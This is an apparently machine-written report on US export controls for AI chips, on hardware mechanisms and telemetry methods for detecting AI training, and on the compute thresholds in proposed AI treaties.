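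At the same time, the government raised tariffs on certain semiconductors, using the same performance thresholds as the export rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

### The gap in available performance

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated how much the rules hold China back by comparing the best NVIDIA chip on sale in the United States, the B300, with the best one NVIDIA could export. The B300 has a TPP of 56,000.

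- Under the rules of early 2025, the best exportable chip was the H20, and the gap was 56,000 ÷ 2,368, or about 23.6 times.
- Once the government allowed exports of the H200, the gap fell to 56,000 ÷ 15,832, or about 3.5 times.

The second gap is the same as under the 2022 rule because the H800 and H200 have the same TPP. In TPP per dollar, the gap fell from 5.2 times to 2.6 times.

These estimates depend heavily on the B300's FP4 speed. In FP16, the B300 is only 15 times as fast as the H20 and 2.3 times as fast as the H200. Its memory bandwidth is twice the H20's and 1.7 times the H200's. A developer who trains in FP4 faces roughly the published gap, while one who mainly runs trained models for a few users faces a much smaller one.

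Rubin has since widened the gap. Its TPP is 8.8 times that of the H200, and its FP16 speed and memory bandwidth are each about four times as high. The calculation also assumes that the controls work and that China has no comparable chips of its own. Del Sozzo and colleagues rate the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, but they cite an estimate that put Huawei's 2025 production capacity at 5.3 per cent of NVIDIA's. The number of chips a country can obtain may therefore matter more than the speed of its best chip.

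### The rules in December 2026

The government's newest rule keeps the technical definitions and adds conditions on customers and uses. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and applies to data centres anywhere that rent computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will provide such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total.

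That total corresponds to about 758 H100s, 214 B300s or 86 Rubin GPUs. One NVL72 rack of Rubin GPUs, at about 10 million, is below the limit, but two racks exceed it. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several linked sites.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. These systems are neural networks and can run on the same GPUs as language models. The exemption therefore depends entirely on how the customer uses the chips, which cannot be determined from a datasheet.

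The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Sales to American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports them. The bureau has formally withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that it never enforced.

For new chips, the government now relies partly on a presumption that certain advanced logic chips are AI chips for data centres, which need a full licence, until someone shows otherwise. Factories that make chips for other companies receive design files but, according to CSET, lack the technology to calculate TPP or performance density from them. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security told factories to investigate any design with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. In a rule from April, the bureau (2026)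 lists three ways to overcome the presumption, which rely on approved chip designers, approved packaging companies or authorised designers. The November rule narrows these options for designers in certain countries.

This approach catches AI chips whose designers hide their purpose, but it also burdens unapproved companies that design gaming or scientific chips. It implies that the technical criteria work only when someone trustworthy supplies the figures.

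The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip certain chips with a way of checking their location. The bill uses the bureau's existing export categories to identify these chips, rather than a new definition of AI chips, so it would also apply to powerful simulation chips.

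## Limits built into chips and checks on how they are used

When one chip can run games, simulations and AI, an export rule can only allow or block the whole chip. Restricting only some of these uses requires a limit built into the chip or a check on what its owner runs. NVIDIA has tried contracts and built-in limits for commercial reasons. In 2026, several researchers measured how reliably an outsider can recognise AI training.

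### NVIDIA's licence clause and mining limiter

Around the start of 2018, NVIDIA changed the driver software licence for its GeForce and Titan cards to forbid their use in data centres. Morris (2018), in *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers*, reported that the change affected large-scale commercial and research users, including those running AI. NVIDIA made an exception for blockchain processing, which then mainly meant mining cryptocurrency. In a later licence, NVIDIA (2025) kept the ban but left the exception out of the clause.

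The clause does not affect gamers, but it is only a contract. A GeForce card runs as fast in a data centre as it does at home, so NVIDIA has to find out about a breach and then act on it. TechRadar's *Here's where Nvidia doesn't want you to run its GeForce GPUs* asked how the company would enforce the clause, and whether a university's neural-network cluster counted as a data centre. These gaps may not matter much to NVIDIA, because the large companies it wants to sell expensive cards to usually avoid breaking contracts. A government trying to stop a determined AI developer could not rely on the developer to comply.

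In February 2021 NVIDIA announced a limit on mining with its new RTX 3060 gaming card, to make it less attractive to cryptocurrency miners, who were buying gaming cards in large numbers (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). The card's driver checked for features of the algorithm used to mine Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and halved the mining speed when it found them. NVIDIA also launched separate mining cards with no graphics output.

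NVIDIA's mining limit on the RTX 3060 applied only to Ethereum-type algorithms, according to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*. Older cards kept their full speed, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that the limit held for about three weeks before NVIDIA accidentally removed it from some cards, and that the company later reinstated it. NVIDIA dropped the limit after Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, because it no longer had a purpose.

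Mining was easier to restrict than AI. Every Ethereum miner had to run the same algorithm, because the network would reject any other result, whereas AI developers can rewrite their programs. Halving a card's speed also hurts a miner more than an AI developer. If a card earns $3 a day and uses $1 of electricity, halving its income cuts the profit from $2 to 50 cents. An AI developer who wants a finished model can buy twice as many cards to make up for the lost speed. A similar limiter for AI would also have to avoid slowing the neural networks that games now run on the same matrix units.

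### Chips that link only to fixed partners

In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public for technical ways to stop restricted chips from working together in large numbers to train powerful AI models. The bureau was considering an exemption for chips with such a limit. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) responded with *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation. They examined two designs, the fixed set and offline licensing.

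A chip in a fixed set has fast links only to partners that the manufacturer has chosen. Suppose NVIDIA sold H100s in sets of eight. Each chip would store the identities of the other seven and refuse fast connections to any other chip. All traffic leaving the set would share an ordinary connection of 10 billion bits per second, or 1.25 GB/s. A developer who tried to train a model with 30 billion parameters on 100 of these sets would run into the following problem:

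1. Each set holds a copy of the model and processes 40,000 tokens per training step. At six operations per parameter and token, this takes 7.2 quadrillion operations, or 1.8 seconds at half of the GPUs' peak FP16 speed.
2. The sets then have to combine their gradients, which take up 60 GB in BF16. Each set sends nearly twice that amount, about 119 GB.
3. At 1.25 GB/s the exchange takes 95 seconds, so each step takes more than 50 times as long as the arithmetic alone.

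Gamers would not notice the limit, since games run on a single card. Cloud gaming would still work, because 10 billion bits per second is enough to stream video to about 200 players at 50 million bits per second each. Companies could also keep running trained models for customers, since text needs very little bandwidth. The design therefore meets the American request, which was about training, but does not restrict large-scale inference.

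The limit would not affect a laboratory whose simulation fits on eight GPUs, but on a supercomputer it would slow simulation almost as much as training. If each GPU is an H100 holding a cubic block of 1,000 grid points a side, a seven-point update takes 4.8 milliseconds per step. Eight blocks form a cube with 2,000 points a side, and its faces contain 192 million bytes that other sets of eight GPUs need. Sending this data at 1.25 GB/s takes 154 milliseconds, about 32 times as long as the update.

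The regulator could allow laboratories larger sets, but those would also be useful for AI. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter and token. Eight H100s running at half their peak FP16 speed would take eight years to do a third of that, while a set of 72 Rubin GPUs would take 80 days. The safe size for a fixed set therefore depends on the speed of its chips and shrinks with each generation.

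Another objection is that developers are learning to train models with less communication. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists low-bandwidth training among the trends that will make hardware limits harder to maintain. A regulator could respond by lowering the bandwidth cap, but that would slow simulations even more.

### Chips that need renewable licences

With offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid licence from a regulator or manufacturer. It would work like this:

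1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a way to check the issuer's digital signature.
2. The issuer signs a licence for that one chip, which allows a certain amount of computing.
3. A meter on the chip counts its work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests clock cycles as one possible measure.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner loads a new licence.

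The owner can load the licence from a file, so the chip does not need an internet connection. A licence for 10^22 operations would last an H100 about 117 days at its full FP16 speed. If someone smuggled the chip to a country under restrictions, the issuer could refuse to renew the licence.

If graphics cards needed renewable licences, millions of gamers would have to renew them with no benefit to themselves, and a card could stop working because its manufacturer had gone out of business. It makes more sense to license only data-centre chips. Laboratories could automate most renewals, but the planned supercomputer Mission would need licences for 2,160 GPUs, and a late renewal could interrupt a simulation that runs for weeks. A laboratory that does secret work, or one in another country, might also object to letting an outside issuer switch off its computer.

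Climate models and language models both use clock cycles, so metering cycles does not show which one a chip is running. Licensing can therefore restrict AI without restricting simulation only if the issuer knows what each owner does with the chips.

Both designs also need chips that resist tampering by their owners. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a capable government acting in secret would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might be ready within months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that estimate. As a commercial incentive, the American think tank CNAS (2024) proposed exempting chips with approved security and governance features from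 new export restrictions.

### Recognising training by its power and memory use

An issuer or inspector could find out what a chip is doing by taking measurements from outside the program it runs. Training repeats a distinctive cycle. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and the weight update that follows mostly moves data through memory, so the GPU briefly draws less power before the next cycle.

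*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists the number of chips, steady use near peak speed, and particular patterns of communication between chips as possible signs of large-scale training. Grid simulations have a different communication pattern, because each GPU mostly exchanges data with its neighbours.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests how well a GPU's own sensors reveal training. It uses nine readings taken once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, on nine NVIDIA models from a laptop chip to the B200. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work. The other work included 65 runs of scientific programs, such as Fourier transforms and simulations of bodies that attract each other, and 36 runs of rendering or video processing.

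Their classifier correctly identified whether a GPU was training in 98.2 per cent of cases, mostly using 30-second stretches of data. It missed 1.1 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of everything else. It was also over 99 per cent accurate on ordinary programs running on a GPU model it had never seen, including gaming cards, provided it had learned from the eight others.

A false-positive rate of 3 per cent is high for continuous monitoring. An hour contains 120 stretches of 30 seconds, so a GPU that was never used for training would trigger almost four false alarms an hour on average. An inspector could reduce these errors by waiting for many alarms in a row, since large training runs last for weeks. But a laboratory whose program consistently looks like training would still be flagged.

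The pattern over time is essential. Rahman and Tajdari also measured the arithmetic intensity of 286 non-training configurations on an H100, most of them inference, and 35 per cent fell within the range typical of training. A rule that flagged any program with high arithmetic intensity would therefore catch a lot of inference, and probably dense scientific calculations too.

The GPU's sensors are also imperfect evidence, because the owner's software reads and reports them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) notes that current GPUs provide little information an outsider can trust, and explores whether the timing of memory operations could help. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method needs chips that protect the readings from tampering.

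An inspector can avoid this problem with a sensor on the power cable. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the cable of an H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. Both this classifier and Rahman and Tajdari's detected most attempts to disguise training, but were less reliable against some unfamiliar disguises.

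The evidence on simulation is weaker than it appears from these percentages. Gargiulo and Kulp's 25 non-AI workloads were an idle GPU and short routines run in a loop, such as a Fourier transform or a sparse matrix multiplication. A real climate program switches between many such routines, reads and writes files, and waits for other computers. None of these experiments used more than one server, so they don't show how well the methods work on a supercomputer.

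Laboratories may also worry about secrecy. Rahman and Tajdari point out that their readings reveal no code, data or model weights. A fast probe on the power cable is more intrusive. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used such physical signals to work out neural networks' structure and weights.

### Checking work against a declaration

An inspector can check whether a GPU is doing what its owner said it would do, rather than looking specifically for training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of an H200 while it generated text, read prompts or sat idle. A program learned the current patterns of these three activities and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches that contained training, although it had been given no examples of training.

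The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 1,000 GPUs would have about 2,700 false alarms a day. The GPU was active for only half an hour of that time, so the rate for a busy data centre is uncertain. The experiment used one small model with 168 million parameters.

Declaring work is fairly easy for a company that runs the same language model all day, but it could be very hard for a scientific laboratory. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared non-AI work. Those alarms were correct, because an alarm means only that the work was undeclared, but a supercomputing centre would have to declare and record every program its scientists use to avoid them. One recording of each program may not be enough. In a smaller test, a recording from a single day led to alarms on 29 per cent of the same text-generation work on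 other days.

Kimpson also found that a classifier can fail on legitimate work it was not trained on. Of two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp, one labelled all of Kimpson's prompt reading as training, while the other labelled only 2.4 per cent of it that way. Prompt reading and training both keep the arithmetic units busy. An inspector would therefore have to test a classifier on a laboratory's own programs before treating its alarms as evidence.

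### Simulations that contain neural networks

Simulation and AI are hardest to tell apart when scientists combine them. A climate laboratory, for example, can train a neural network to imitate a detailed model of clouds, then use the network in its climate program instead of running the detailed model at every time step. A single job can include ordinary simulation, training and inference, and some programs keep training the network while the simulation runs.

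None of the three data sets from 2026 includes a program of this kind, so the error rate for classifying one is unknown. Even with better measurements, the regulator would have to decide whether the rule should cover the laboratory's program, because it does train a neural network and a classifier that labels it as training would be correct. Emulated double precision could make classification harder, since it makes heavy use of the matrix units for the same 8-bit multiplications that AI uses.

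How much training is done is often a better guide than whether any is done. Suppose the cloud network has 100 million parameters and learns from 10 billion data points, with six operations per parameter for each data point. Training it would take 6 × 10^18 operations, which an H100 could finish in less than four hours at half its peak speed. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 500,000 times as many. A rule with a high enough threshold could exempt most scientific networks of this size, but a laboratory that trained a very large scientific model would still exceed it.

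### Cluster sizes in proposed treaties

Several proposals for international agreements on AI use such thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which give numbers. One is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The table converts limits on operations per second into H100s at their FP16 speed. "Oversight" means a licence or monitoring.

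| Proposal | Training run: oversight above | Training run: ban above | Cluster: oversight above | Cluster: ban above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 operations | 10^24 | 16 H100s | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10^25 | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 | about 100 H100s | about 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | about 1,000 H100s | about 100,000 H100s |

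Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to fit their limits on training. At half their peak FP8 speed, these chips take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, the banned level. An owner could therefore do small training runs without supervision but could not reach the banned level quickly.

Their draft does not exempt any type of chip, because they see no clear line between AI chips and others. It adds up the chips' total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules, and also sets a limit on total memory. By the figures given earlier, a site would exceed one of these limits with:

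- 38 RTX 5090 gaming cards;
- 17 H100s;
- three of AMD's MI430X scientific GPUs, because of their large memory;
- two Rubin GPUs.

Scher and colleagues argue that hobbyists would not cross the threshold by accident, for instance by keeping a few old games consoles, which is true of almost all individuals. But the draft counts chips in the same place as one cluster, so it could cover a gaming café or a small cloud gaming site with 38 RTX 5090s. Such businesses could keep operating, but inspectors would monitor them.

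The draft also lists "every supercomputer" as an example of a cluster that it covers. Laboratories could still run simulations, but they would have to admit inspectors. Governments would have to update a register of the chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved them. The draft also asks governments to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as other computers, which would be awkward for supercomputers that combine the two. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues concede that separating them may not be worth the inconvenience.

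When a rule limits operations per second, the restrictions on a supercomputer can depend on which number format is used to measure its speed. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10^17 operations per second and impose a ban above 10^19. The Mission supercomputer's 2,160 Rubin GPUs will reach about 7 × 10^16 operations per second in FP64, 9 × 10^18 in FP16 and 4 × 10^19 in FP8. Mission would therefore be unrestricted if inspectors counted FP64 operations, need a licence if they counted FP16, and be illegal if they counted FP8.

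Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards and general-purpose processors out of their analysis, and Rahman and Tajdari note that most proposals do not cover consumer hardware. Exempting gaming cards might not remain safe as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given AI capability to a third each year. If that continued, a cluster limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below the computing power of a single RTX 5090 after a little over three years. Scher and colleagues consider it wrong to monitor people's home computers and would instead restrict research on better algorithms, which would place the burden on AI researchers rather than gamers.

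Low thresholds are also hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually detect a site with 10,000 H100s, which uses about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. A cluster at the 16-chip limit is two servers, so inspectors would have to find it through sales records, informants and owners' declarations. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.
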